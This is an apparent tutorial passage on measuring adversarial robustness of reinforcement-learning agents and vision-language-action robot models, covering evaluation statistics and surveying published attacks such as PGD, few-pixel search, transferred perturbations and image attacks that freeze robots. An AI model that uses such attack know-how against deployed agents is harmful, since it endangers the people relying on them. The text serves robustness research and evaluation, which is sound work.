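We find the area by joining the points with straight lines. The first agent's return averages 95 between budgets 0 and 1, and 55 between budgets 1 and 3, so its area is 95 × 1 + 55 × 2 = 205. Dividing by the width of 3 and the clean return of 100 gives 68%. The same calculation gives the second agent an area of 190, or 63%. The first agent has the larger area, but the second has more than twice the return at the largest budget and a higher halving budget.

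The result also depends on which budgets the evaluator chose. A plain average of the three measured returns gives both agents 70, because it ignores the wider gap between budgets 1 and 3. If both curves stayed flat after budget 3, extending the range beyond 3.5 would give the second agent the larger area. Evaluators should therefore choose the range before seeing the results, based on the changes an attacker could plausibly make.

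The halving budget is usefully expressed in the attacker's units, but it ignores how the return changes at larger budgets. An agent whose return falls to 49% of its unattacked value and stays there gets the same score as one whose return falls to zero just after that point. Since the attacked return is an upper bound on the worst-case return, the measured halving budget is also an upper bound, and a better attacker might halve the return with a smaller budget.

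Measured average return sometimes rises as ε grows, because a gradient attack can be less effective at searching a larger region. The true worst-case return can't rise, since an attacker with a budget of 3 can always use a perturbation of size 1. The rises disappear if each point on the curve is the lowest average return found at that ε or any smaller one.

### Bad episodes

An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose one agent scores a return of 90 in each of 100 attacked episodes, while another scores 100 in 95 episodes and 0 in the other five. The second agent has the higher average, 95 against 90, but its CVaR for the worst 5% of episodes is 0, while the first agent's is 90. The CVaR could matter more than the average for a robot that might break.

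CVaR is the average return over the lowest-return episodes under one attacker. Estimating it takes many episodes, since the worst 5% of 50 episodes is only two or three. It is easy to confuse with worst-case return, which is the average over all episodes under the most damaging attacker.

### Matching agents on clean return

If two agents have the same clean return, and it is above both zero and the return of random play, they rank in the same order by attacked return, ratio and ratio above random. Matching agents on clean return therefore avoids the conflict between points and ratios. A difference under attack then can't simply reflect one agent's greater skill at the game.

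Two agents that Andam and colleagues trained on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had clean returns within 2% of each other, 4,903 for the SA agent and 4,983 for the RaC-SA agent. Under the most damaging attack on each, their returns fell to 3,796 and 4,802, widening the gap from 80 to 1,006.

An early selection rule was much looser. Huang and colleagues trained five policies for each game and algorithm and kept up to three that scored at least 80% of the maximum. This rule excluded failed training runs, but agents with scores of 100 and 80 could both pass.

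Two agents' clean returns should count as similar if they differ by less than a margin δ, which the evaluator sets in advance. The margin should be much smaller than the difference in attacked return the evaluator hopes to detect, and too small to matter to anyone using the agents.

Reporting that the clean returns show "no significant difference" isn't enough. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, and that with enough data even a trivial effect becomes significant. Suppose an evaluator runs ten episodes per agent, each agent's returns have a standard deviation of 60, and the averages differ by 40. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −16 to 96. The difference isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a difference of 90 points.

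An equivalence test assumes that the agents' clean returns differ by at least δ unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator calculates a 90% interval for the difference in clean return and accepts the match only if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. With δ = 10, the ten-episode comparison fails. With 1,000 episodes per agent, the interval extends about 4.4 points on either side of the measured difference, so a measured difference of up to about 5.6 points in either direction would pass.

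If the finished agents differ in skill, an earlier checkpoint of the better one might match the other. Comparing these two tests robustness at equal skill, but it doesn't show which finished agent to use. The evaluator should check the match on new episodes, because a checkpoint chosen for hitting a target score may have done so by luck.

### How choosing the best result biases it

Choosing a checkpoint by its attacked return causes a larger problem, because the highest measurement tends to overestimate the true return. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true attacked return of 200, and each measurement has a standard error of 20. The highest of the ten measurements will average about 231, and with 100 checkpoints it will average about 250. A researcher who tries 100 checkpoints of one agent and ten of another would therefore give the first an advantage of about 19 points on average, even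 if the agents were equally robust.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call this maximisation bias and describe a common remedy. The researcher chooses the best configuration using one set of runs, measures it on a new set, and reports only the new results. They also recommend giving each algorithm the same number of configurations to choose from.

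Agarwal and colleagues found that a similar choice had reversed a published ranking of CURL and DER, two algorithms that learn Atari games from a small amount of play. CURL's published results came from a protocol that involved taking a maximum, which made CURL look better than DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those reported for CURL.

Testing on new episodes removes the bias from lucky episodes, but not the bias from a failed attack. If PGD works poorly against one of the ten checkpoints because that checkpoint's gradients are uninformative, the checkpoint will have the highest attacked return in every PGD test, including those on new episodes. Choosing by attacked return therefore favours agents on which the attack fails as well as agents that are robust. To separate the two, the final test needs at least one attack that wasn't used to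 choose the checkpoint.

Choosing the strongest of many attacks tends to make an agent look less robust than it is. If several attacks are equally strong, the one with the lowest measured return was probably tested on episodes that happened to go badly for the agent, so its measured return is too low. Running that attack again on new episodes corrects this.

### Training seeds and evaluation episodes

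Results vary mainly because episodes have random starting positions and other chance events, and because networks start with random weights, which affect the experience they learn from. A number called a seed sets the random choices in a program, so researchers often speak of training with several seeds.

Thousands of attacked episodes can show how robust one network is to that attack without showing how robust the next network trained with the same algorithm will be. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to an individual rat and an algorithm to a subspecies. Running one rat through a maze a thousand times tells you a lot about that rat but little about the rest of its subspecies.

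Suppose that attacked returns have a standard deviation of 50 between networks and 100 between episodes of the same network. With n networks and m episodes each, the standard error of the average is:

√(50²/n + 100²/(n × m))

Testing one network for 10,000 episodes gives a standard error of 50, almost all of it from the choice of network. Testing ten networks for 20 episodes each reduces the standard error to 17 with one-fiftieth as many episodes in total. Treating episodes from the same network as independent understates the standard error. With ten networks and 100 episodes each, the correct value is about 16, but treating the episodes as 1,000 independent results would give 3.5.

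The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Even a few seeds can miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN agents on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and found that about 5% of them performed very badly. At that rate, a researcher who trains ten agents has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. In this case, about 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately.

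If a game has no randomness and a DQN agent always takes its top-scoring action, every clean episode is identical, so running more of them adds no information. Evaluators avoid this by varying the start of each game or using "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose.

### Intervals and interquartile means

A confidence interval shows how precisely the results determine an average. For roughly bell-shaped data, it extends t × s/√n either side of the average, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of networks, and t depends on n. For a 95% interval, Patterson and colleagues give t = 4.303 for three networks and 2.262 for ten, so the interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side with three networks and 0.7 with ten.

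A bootstrap interval doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. With ten networks, the evaluator draws ten results from the original ten, allowing repeats, and averages them. The evaluator does this thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. For results from several games, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified version that resamples the runs within each game separately. They tested it using 200 runs of DER on 26 Atari games and found that the intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

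The comparison depends on the confidence interval for the difference between the agents' average returns under attack. Suppose those averages are 100 and 130, each with a standard error of 10. The separate 95% intervals, 80 to 120 and 110 to 150, overlap, but the interval for the difference is 2 to 58, which excludes zero. Giving both agents the same starting positions and analysing the results in pairs can narrow this interval, because a difficult start is likely to affect both.

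If an evaluator tests several attacks and budgets, some differences will appear by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant. The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggests the Bonferroni correction, which here means using 99.75% intervals instead of 95% ones.

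Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising results across games with the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A plain mean can depend heavily on one or two games with extreme scores, while a median is unaffected by how badly an agent does on nearly half the games. The IQM avoids both problems and needs fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. Agarwal and colleagues also plot the share of runs that score above each threshold, to show the whole spread.

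The IQM is less suitable for attacked episodes in a single game. If an attack makes an agent return 0 in 20 of 100 episodes and 5,000 in the rest, the mean is 4,000 but the IQM is 5,000, because the IQM discards the lowest quarter of episodes, which includes all 20 failures. Patterson and colleagues similarly warn that leaving out the rare training runs in which DQN fails catastrophically ignores a real shortcoming of the algorithm. Worst-case return is an expected value, and the mean return under an attack estimates an upper bound on it. The IQM may not, because if a few episodes have very high returns, it can fall below the worst-case return.

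Someone who plans to train a single agent and use it may care less about the average than about how badly that agent could perform. For them, Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, which estimates the range that contains the scores of, say, 90% of the agents an algorithm produces. More runs make the estimate more accurate, but the interval doesn't shrink to a point as a confidence interval does.

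### A large evaluation in practice

The evaluation by Andam and colleagues shows how much work a thorough comparison can take. They tested eight training methods on three simulated robots with continuous actions, so their scores say nothing directly about discrete-action agents, but the design would also suit a DQN. It had four stages:

1. They trained agents with many settings and three training seeds, and selected some by clean return.
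2. They tested these against 40 attackers and discarded those that did badly.
3. They ran the full set of attackers against the remaining agents.
4. For each method and robot, they reported the agent that did best under attack.

The full set had 2,328 attackers, from 776 combinations of settings each run with three random seeds. The earlier studies cited had 30, 50 or 216. The attackers came from three families (Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD), all of which have to be trained against each agent before use. Each attack was tested on 1,000 episodes, 50 for each of 20 evaluation seeds. The main score was the lowest interquartile mean (IQM) across the three families.

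Using several families of attack exposed a weakness that Robust SARSA alone would have missed. On HalfCheetah, an agent trained with RaC-Radial ranked second of eight under Robust SARSA, with a return of 4,681. SA-RL reduced its return to 3,728, which put it seventh.

The attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours for each method and robot, or 33,168 in total, not counting the tests used to choose the agents. Training an agent took two to three hours. Gradient attacks on a DQN need no training, so a similar search over their settings would take less compute.

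The fourth stage introduces the selection bias described above, because it uses the same evaluation to choose the agent and report its return. With 1,000 episodes, luck probably adds little to this bias on HalfCheetah, where the RaC-SA agent's returns had a standard deviation of around 90. It could add more on Walker2d, a walking robot, where some standard deviations were close to 2,000. Those large values also suggest that some episodes had returns far below the IQM.

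The 20 evaluation seeds also don't measure how much agents from the same method vary. Each reported figure describes one selected agent, so the results compare the best agents each search found. They don't establish whether a typical agent from one method is more robust than a typical agent from another.

### A worked comparison of two DQN agents

Suppose an engineer has two trained DQNs, A and B, for the same Atari game and wants to know which is more robust at ε = 1/255. The numbers in this example are invented.

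1. **Fix the plan.** Before running any attack, the engineer chooses average attacked return as the main measure and sets a margin of 10 points for clean return. Both agents will always take their top-scoring action, and the game will use sticky actions.

2. **Check the match.** Each agent plays 1,000 clean episodes with the same list of starting seeds. A averages 402 and B averages 399. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 70, so the standard error is 70/√1,000 = 2.2. The 90% interval for the difference is −0.6 to 6.6, which lies inside ±10, so the agents match.

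3. **Tune the attack on each agent separately.** The engineer tries the same 24 attacks on both agents, with 50 episodes each. They include PGD with the margin loss, PGD with the cross-entropy loss at several temperatures, and targeted PGD that picks the reachable action with the lowest Q-value, all with various step sizes and random starts. Targeted PGD does the most damage to A, leaving an average of 210. The margin loss does the most damage to B, leaving 152.

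4. **Measure again on new episodes.** Each agent faces its most damaging attack for 500 new episodes, again with matching starting seeds. A averages 221 and B averages 158. Both are slightly higher than before, as we would expect after choosing the lowest of 24 results.

5. **Calculate the interval.** The average difference is 63. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 140, so the standard error is 140/√500 = 6.3 and the 95% interval is 51 to 75. A bootstrap that resamples the 500 pairs should give a similar answer.

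6. **Report the result with its conditions.** The engineer writes that A's attacked return was 63 points higher than B's (95% interval 51 to 75) at ε = 1/255, under the strongest of 24 gradient attacks on each. The report also gives both clean returns, the flip rates, the average of the worst 25 episodes for each agent, and the attacked returns at other budgets.

The interval covers luck in the episodes but not the chance that a stronger attack would reverse the ranking.

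To compare the two training methods, the engineer would need to use the network as the unit of analysis. Suppose the engineer trains ten networks with each method, checks that the methods match on clean return, and repeats steps 3 and 4 for every network. The average return under attack is 205 for A's method and 165 for B's, with a standard deviation of 55 between networks. The standard error of the difference is 55 × √(2/10) = 24.6, and the 95% interval for the 40-point difference is −12 to 92. Because this interval includes zero, the engineer could report that network A withstood these attacks better than network B, but not that A's training method produces more robust networks.

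## Experiments on ordinarily trained agents under the same attack

Since 2017, researchers have attacked agents trained to play the same game with different algorithms. None of the agents had been trained to resist attacks. In several of these experiments, DQN agents lost more of their return than agents trained with policy-gradient algorithms such as A3C and PPO, which adjust the action probabilities directly to increase reward. But some of the results conflict, and the agents usually differed in other ways besides the algorithm.

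### Three algorithms on four Atari games

Huang and colleagues trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how far each training update can move the policy. All the agents had the same network architecture, apart from the meaning of the outputs. The researchers discarded low-scoring networks, which left at most three for each combination of game and algorithm, and only one for some, such as A3C on Seaquest.

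They then attacked each network with FGSM, using several budgets and all three norms, and averaged the return over ten episodes. The attacks sharply lowered returns in every game and for every algorithm. In many cases, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so rounding the altered frame to 8 bits would erase the change. An attacker with this budget has to alter the numbers inside the agent's software, because changes to the on-screen picture would be too coarse. At the same ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage, as we would expect, because it constrains the changes least.

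The DQN agents were more susceptible than the others, especially to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This is suggestive but weak evidence about the algorithms, because it rests on these few networks and ten episodes per result.

### Attacks computed on a different network

An attacker who can't see the victim's weights can train a substitute network, compute perturbations on it and add them to the victim's observations. The attack "transfers" if the perturbations still lower the victim's return. Huang and colleagues tested transfer in two settings. In the first, the attacker knew the victim's algorithm and network design but not its starting weights, and used another network trained in the same way. In the second, the attacker didn't know the algorithm either and used a network trained with a different one.

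Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the target agent. White-box attacks lowered returns the most, followed by attacks computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm, then attacks computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm. This last kind still lowered returns significantly in most games, especially at larger budgets. With the ℓ1 norm, it was nearly as effective as white-box attacks for most combinations of game and algorithm. This may be because an ℓ1 attack can add something like a fake ball to the image, which would mislead any network that has learned to follow the ball.

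The method is still in use. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who trains a DQN as the substitute for an unknown PPO agent.

These results also show that an evaluator comparing two agents needs to compute a separate attack on each. If the evaluator computes perturbations on agent A and applies the same ones to both A and B, A faces a white-box attack while B faces only a transferred one. B will then tend to look more robust even if the two are equally fragile.

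### Computed changes against random noise

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent playing Pong. The noise added a random amount between 0 and β to each pixel. It had little effect on the agent's score at β = 0.02 or below, but severely reduced it at 0.05. FGSM was effective at 0.001, one-fiftieth of that level. The comparison may understate the gap, because this noise brightens the whole frame, and noise centred on zero might have done less damage.

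Kos and Song also varied the timing of the attack, with ε fixed at 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect. Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one each time, with a tenth of the gradient computations. They also tried perturbing frames only when the agent's value estimate was high, which tends to happen when it is about to score. This perturbed about 120 frames per episode, compared with about 125 when perturbing every tenth frame, and did much more damage.

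To see why small changes worked, Kos and Song mapped the agent's choices around a single frame. They moved the frame by varying amounts in the direction of the FGSM perturbation and in a random perpendicular direction, and recorded the most common action at each point. The map was a patchwork of small regions, so a short move in many directions led to a different action. Pong's six joystick actions have only three distinct effects (stay still, move up or move down), but the map was still fragmented after Kos and Song merged actions with the same effect.

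### Attacks on a few pixels

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested how few pixels an attacker needs to change. Their attacker could alter between one and ten pixels of a frame, by any amount, and could see the network's outputs but not its weights. They attacked agents trained to play six Atari games with DQN, PPO, A2C (a variant of A3C) or ACKTR (another policy-gradient algorithm). All the agents had the same network design and were trained for 40 million steps.

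Without gradients, the attacker searched by trial and error:

1. Generate ten candidate changes, each with a set of pixel positions and new values.
2. Show each one to the network and compute the margin loss on the action probabilities.
3. Keep the best candidates, then combine and randomly alter them to make new ones.
4. Stop when a candidate changes the action, or after 400 tries.

In most games, changing four pixels or fewer ruined the agents' scores. On Breakout, changing one pixel cut the return of all four agents by more than half. The DQN agent's score on Qbert fell from 10,000 to 0 with two pixels changed.

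High clean returns did not guarantee robustness. On Space Invaders, the A2C agent scored higher than the DQN agent without an attack, but its score fell faster as the attacker changed more pixels. Huang and colleagues found the reverse pattern, although the attacks were very different.

Other results from the same study show how a rule for when to attack can distort a comparison between agents. The attacker struck only when the agent seemed confident, which Qu and colleagues measured by the entropy of its action probabilities, scaled from 0 when the agent is certain to 1 when all actions are equally likely. For DQN, they obtained the probabilities by applying a softmax to the Q-values. Suppose a DQN's Q-values are (1.00, 0.99, 0.95). The softmax gives about (0.34, 0.34, 0.32), with an entropy of almost exactly 1, even if the agent always takes the first action. A PPO agent with probabilities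 of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) has an entropy of 0.34. An attacker who strikes whenever entropy is below 0.5 would attack the PPO agent but not the DQN.

Something similar happened on Pong and Seaquest, where the DQN agents' scores held up until Qu and colleagues raised the threshold close to 1, while the PPO agents' scores fell at much lower thresholds. They attribute the difference to fewer of the DQN agents' frames being attacked. DQN could still be very fragile when it was attacked. On Breakout, changing one pixel per frame in an average of six out of 535 frames reduced the DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7.

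### An A3C agent that withstood PGD

The largest reported gap between DQN and a policy-gradient agent comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The paper is mainly about RADIAL, a method of training agents to resist attack, but the researchers also tested ordinary DQN and A3C agents as baselines. They attacked every frame with 10-step untargeted PGD, and each agent took its top-scoring action. They averaged the results over 20 episodes.

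| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Greedy worst case, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,109.0 | 1,102.5 | 534.5 | 115.0 | 0.5 |
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 | −21 |
| Pong | A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | −17.9 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 | 0 |

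PGD perturbations of 1/255 made the DQN agents fail but lowered the A3C agents' scores by at most about 10%. At 5/255, the A3C agents failed as well.

The A3C agents look much less robust in the last column. To calculate it, Oikarinen and colleagues worked out limits on how far any permitted perturbation could move each action's score. At every step, they made the agent take the lowest-rated action that these limits could not rule out. The A3C agents did as badly as the DQN agents on this measure. Because the limits can be loose, it may be that no permitted perturbation would trigger some of those actions, so the low returns don't prove that a successful attack exists. The A3C agent's worst-case return on Pong could therefore be anywhere from −21 to 21.

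Oikarinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the A3C agents' resistance to PGD. One is that their network included max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of each group of neighbouring values and so ignore many small changes. The other is that A3C training involves more randomness, so the agents perform better when an untargeted attack causes occasional random actions.

Neither explanation is specific enough to be conclusive. Max-pooling passes the gradient back only through the largest value in each group, so it may make the attacker's search harder as well as making the agent more stable. DQN agents also take random actions in training, and these agents still did so on 5% of steps at the end of exploration, or 1% on RoadRunner.

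A third possibility is that the attack was weak. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that PGD sometimes raised an agent's score, or did less damage with a larger budget than with a smaller one. They took this as a sign that untargeted PGD is weak, because it tries only to change the agent's action and may replace it with a better one. They didn't offer this as an explanation of the A3C results, but it could be part of one.

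They also found that ordinary PPO agents kept much of their score under small attacks in three games from ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. On the training levels of Fruitbot, for example, the score fell from 30.2 to 25.7 at 1/255 and to 8.8 at 5/255. The test included no DQN agent, so it does not show whether a DQN would have done worse.

### Whether DQN agents are less robust

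Several agents trained with A3C or its close relatives failed under small attacks, which is evidence against the idea that these algorithms make agents resistant to them. The A3C agent that Kos and Song attacked on Pong failed under single-step FGSM at 0.001. On the same game, the A3C agent that Oikarinen and colleagues attacked lost nothing under 10-step PGD at 3/255, a budget about 12 times larger.

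*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives further evidence against the claim. At a budget of 0.008, about 2/255, FGSM and PGD each reduced an A2C agent's Pong score from 21 to about −21. Random noise at the same budget left it at 21. On Qbert and BeamRider, every gradient attack in the study reduced A2C agents' returns from above 13,000 to below 600.

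So a policy-gradient algorithm does not by itself protect an agent. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that DQN may produce fragile agents more often, but the existing comparisons can't separate the effect of the algorithm from several other differences.

Huang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues each used a single network design for all their agents, but Oikarinen and colleagues used different designs for their DQN and A3C agents. Their DQN, which Zhang and colleagues had already released, had three convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for local patterns) and no pooling. Their A3C agent had four convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling.

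The agents also trained for different lengths of time. In the same study, the DQN trained for 6 million steps and the A3C agent for 20 million. Huang and colleagues trained their A3C and TRPO agents for 200 million steps each, and DQN for two days. Longer training could make a policy more or less robust, and it also changes the clean return. On RoadRunner, the ordinary DQN scored about 9,000 points more than the A3C agent before any attack.

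Agents also differ in how they turn scores into actions. Huang and colleagues describe their A3C and TRPO policies as stochastic, meaning that they sample actions according to their probabilities, while their DQN agents always took the top-scoring action. Suppose an attack changes the probabilities of two actions from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55). An agent that always takes the more probable action switches every time, while an agent that samples takes the first action only slightly less often, 45% of the time instead of 55%. Sampling can also make an attack more effective. A change from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.55, 0.45) doesn't affect an agent that always takes the more probable action, but it makes a sampling agent take the second action nine times as often. Sampling can't explain the gap that Oikarinen and colleagues found, because all their agents took the top-scoring action.

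The scale of the scores could also contribute to the gap, if the A3C agents were so confident that PGD had almost no gradient to follow. In these experiments, an FGSM perturbation of a Pong frame, computed against a DQN agent, left some patches unchanged because the gradient there was zero (*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2021). Extreme scores would make the gradient zero across the whole frame, so these patches probably have another cause. They still leave part of the attacker's budget unused.

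Every agent in a given game has the same number of actions, so that number can't explain a gap between agents within the game, but it does make results from different games hard to combine. The number of duplicate actions also matters. In Pong, switching the agent from one "move up" action to the other doesn't affect the game. An agent whose two highest-scoring actions are duplicates may therefore look robust to an attack that stops as soon as the action changes.

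### A design that would isolate the cause

To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the network, a researcher could train four groups of agents on the same games and inputs, using DQN and A3C each with and without max-pooling. If pooling makes agents resistant, both groups with pooling should keep more of their return under attack. If A3C makes them resistant, both A3C groups should keep more. If only the A3C agents with pooling resist, the resistance depends on combining the two.

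Several other details would need to be the same for every group:

- Each group has at least ten networks per game.
- The researcher saves checkpoints throughout training, then compares the groups both after the same number of steps and at matched clean returns.
- Every agent takes its top-scoring action. Testing the A3C agents a second time with sampling would show how much that choice matters, without any retraining.
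- The attacker perturbs every frame and uses the margin loss on raw scores, with the step size and number of steps tuned separately for each network.

Oikarinen and colleagues report that an A3C training run took about four hours on a machine with 16 processor workers and four graphics cards. Training ten networks in each of the two A3C groups on three games would therefore take about 240 hours, or ten days, which is manageable.

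The researcher could test their explanation about random actions more easily by replacing a fixed percentage of each trained agent's actions with random ones, without altering any observations. If the A3C agents lose much less return than the DQN agents, this would support the explanation. If both groups lose about the same, the resistance to PGD must have another source.

### Agents with memory

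Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, changed the network but kept the type of learning the same. They compared DQN with DRQN (deep recurrent Q-network), which replaces one of DQN's layers with a recurrent layer that carries information forward from earlier observations. They reasoned that an agent under attack sees only a distorted version of the true state, and that remembering earlier observations can help in such problems. For example, if a cart appears to jump to a position it couldn't have reached in one step, an agent with memory has the information to discount that observation.

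The experiments tested the agents on MountainCar and CartPole against the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues at ε = 0.05.

| Task | Average loss, DQN | Average loss, DRQN |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| CartPole | 5.3% | 3.8% |

These losses are measured in discounted return, and discounting can make the damage look smaller. In a separate test on MountainCar, the gradient attack lowered the average undiscounted return from −103.4 to −134.6, a loss of about 30%.

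The agents with memory did better on both tasks, but Russo and Proutiere had three DQN policies and only one DRQN policy for each task, so the difference could come from that one network. The attack may also have been less well suited to DRQN. A false observation can corrupt the agent's memory and affect its later decisions, but an attacker who considers only the current decision won't exploit this. On CartPole, a stronger attacker that Russo and Proutiere trained caused losses of 16.8% for DQN and 14.5% for DRQN, a smaller relative gap. Zhang and colleagues also reported in 2021 that a policy with memory can be more robust.

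### Recent comparisons and robot policies that output tokens

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to test ordinary discrete-action agents from different algorithms under the same white-box attack. Mohan and colleagues compared DQN and PPO, but their PPO agent for lunar landing was near-random, so we can learn little from it. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) attacks DQN agents on Atari games and PPO agents on simulated robots, so the task changes along with the algorithm. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same attacks on four agents that learn an internal model of their environment, but these agents have continuous actions.

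Some newer comparisons involve much larger networks, such as vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control a robot using a camera image and a written instruction. *FreezeVLA* (2025) explains that these models typically represent continuous movements as discrete tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. The network gives each possible token a probability, as a game-playing agent does with joystick moves, though one movement can take several tokens. The attack alters the camera image to stop the robot from acting. The attacker has full access to the network but doesn't know what instruction the user will give, so it optimises the image against a set of difficult instructions.

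*AttackVLA* (2025) tested three such models, OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, in simulation. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded in freezing the robot.

| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.0% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| FreezeVLA | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| RoboGCG | nearly 80% | 6.9% | no effect |

π0-fast was almost immune to PGD, but FreezeVLA froze it more than half the time. OpenVLA was slightly more robust than SpatialVLA under PGD but less robust under FreezeVLA, so testing with PGD alone would have been misleading. π0-fast was the most robust of the three models under all three attacks, which is stronger evidence than a result from any one attack. It could still do worse against an attack designed around its weaknesses, which these experiments didn't test.

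*AttackVLA* suggests that how a model turns movements into tokens affects its robustness. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into bins and gives each bin a token, while π0-fast compresses a sequence of movements into tokens. As with DQN and A3C, the models also differ in other ways, including the language models they build on and their training data. Testing the explanation would require training the same model once with each scheme. The success rates also include only attacks that froze the robot, so an attack that made a robot drop a cup would not count as a success, even though the task had failed.

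## Tests of whether the attack itself has failed

When PGD leaves an agent's return almost unchanged, as it did for the A3C agents on Pong and BankHeist at 1/255, few harmful perturbations may exist within the budget, or PGD may have failed to find them. The attacked return looks the same either way. Researchers who attack image classifiers met this problem first and developed tests that help tell the two cases apart. Most of these tests also work on agents, but some need changing because the attacker aims to lower the return.

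### Gradient masking in image classifiers

A network shows gradient masking when gradient attacks on it fail even though harmful perturbations exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attackers, but seven relied on gradient masking that followed from their design. It took three forms:

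- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors. The attacker runs the network as usual but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from one computation to the next because the defence adds randomness. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
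- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defence passes its input through many rounds of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through those rounds.

With these repairs, Athalye and colleagues reduced six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh to 55%.

A network can also unintentionally learn to mask its gradients during training. Ordinary agents have no added defence, so the main concerns are learned masking and numerical errors, such as Q-values so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it. The degree matters when comparing agents, because if two agents are equally fragile, the one with more masking will look more robust.

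In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned the lessons from broken defences into a checklist for evaluators. They warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item, and that some of the strongest defences fail some items. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) cites 13 later defences that were still less robust than their developers had estimated.

Croce and Hein tried to make the evaluation automatic with AutoAttack, a 2020 ensemble that runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two use Auto-PGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the ratio loss aimed at nine alternative labels in turn. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. If any of the four changes an image's label, the classifier has failed on that image. For all but one of 49 published classifiers, accuracy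 under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of attacks and describes a public leaderboard that scores more than 120 defended classifiers with AutoAttack. According to Mohan and colleagues, reinforcement learning still lacks a widely adopted equivalent.

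### What changes when the target is an agent

An agent that takes its top-scoring action is a classifier at any single observation, with actions as its labels, so tests of classifier attacks that use one input at a time also apply to attacks on the agent. An evaluator can save 1,000 observations from each agent's episodes, attack each one separately, and record the final loss and the share of actions that changed. If an attack that should be stronger reaches a lower loss on these observations than a weaker one, its search has failed.

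The return is harder to interpret, because a changed action may be harmless or even helpful. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that perturbations cascade through an episode and compound over time. A slightly better search at each step could therefore lower the return a great deal, or raise it by moving the agent into a safer situation. The tests are therefore worth running on both saved observations and whole episodes, but an unexpected loss on saved observations is much stronger evidence that something is wrong than an unexpected return.

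Passing the tests also proves less for an agent than for a classifier, because even a perfect search at every step can overlook long-term effects. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) makes this criticism of gradient attacks. (The "gradient-masked" in its title refers to a mask that selects which features to perturb.)

### The tests one by one

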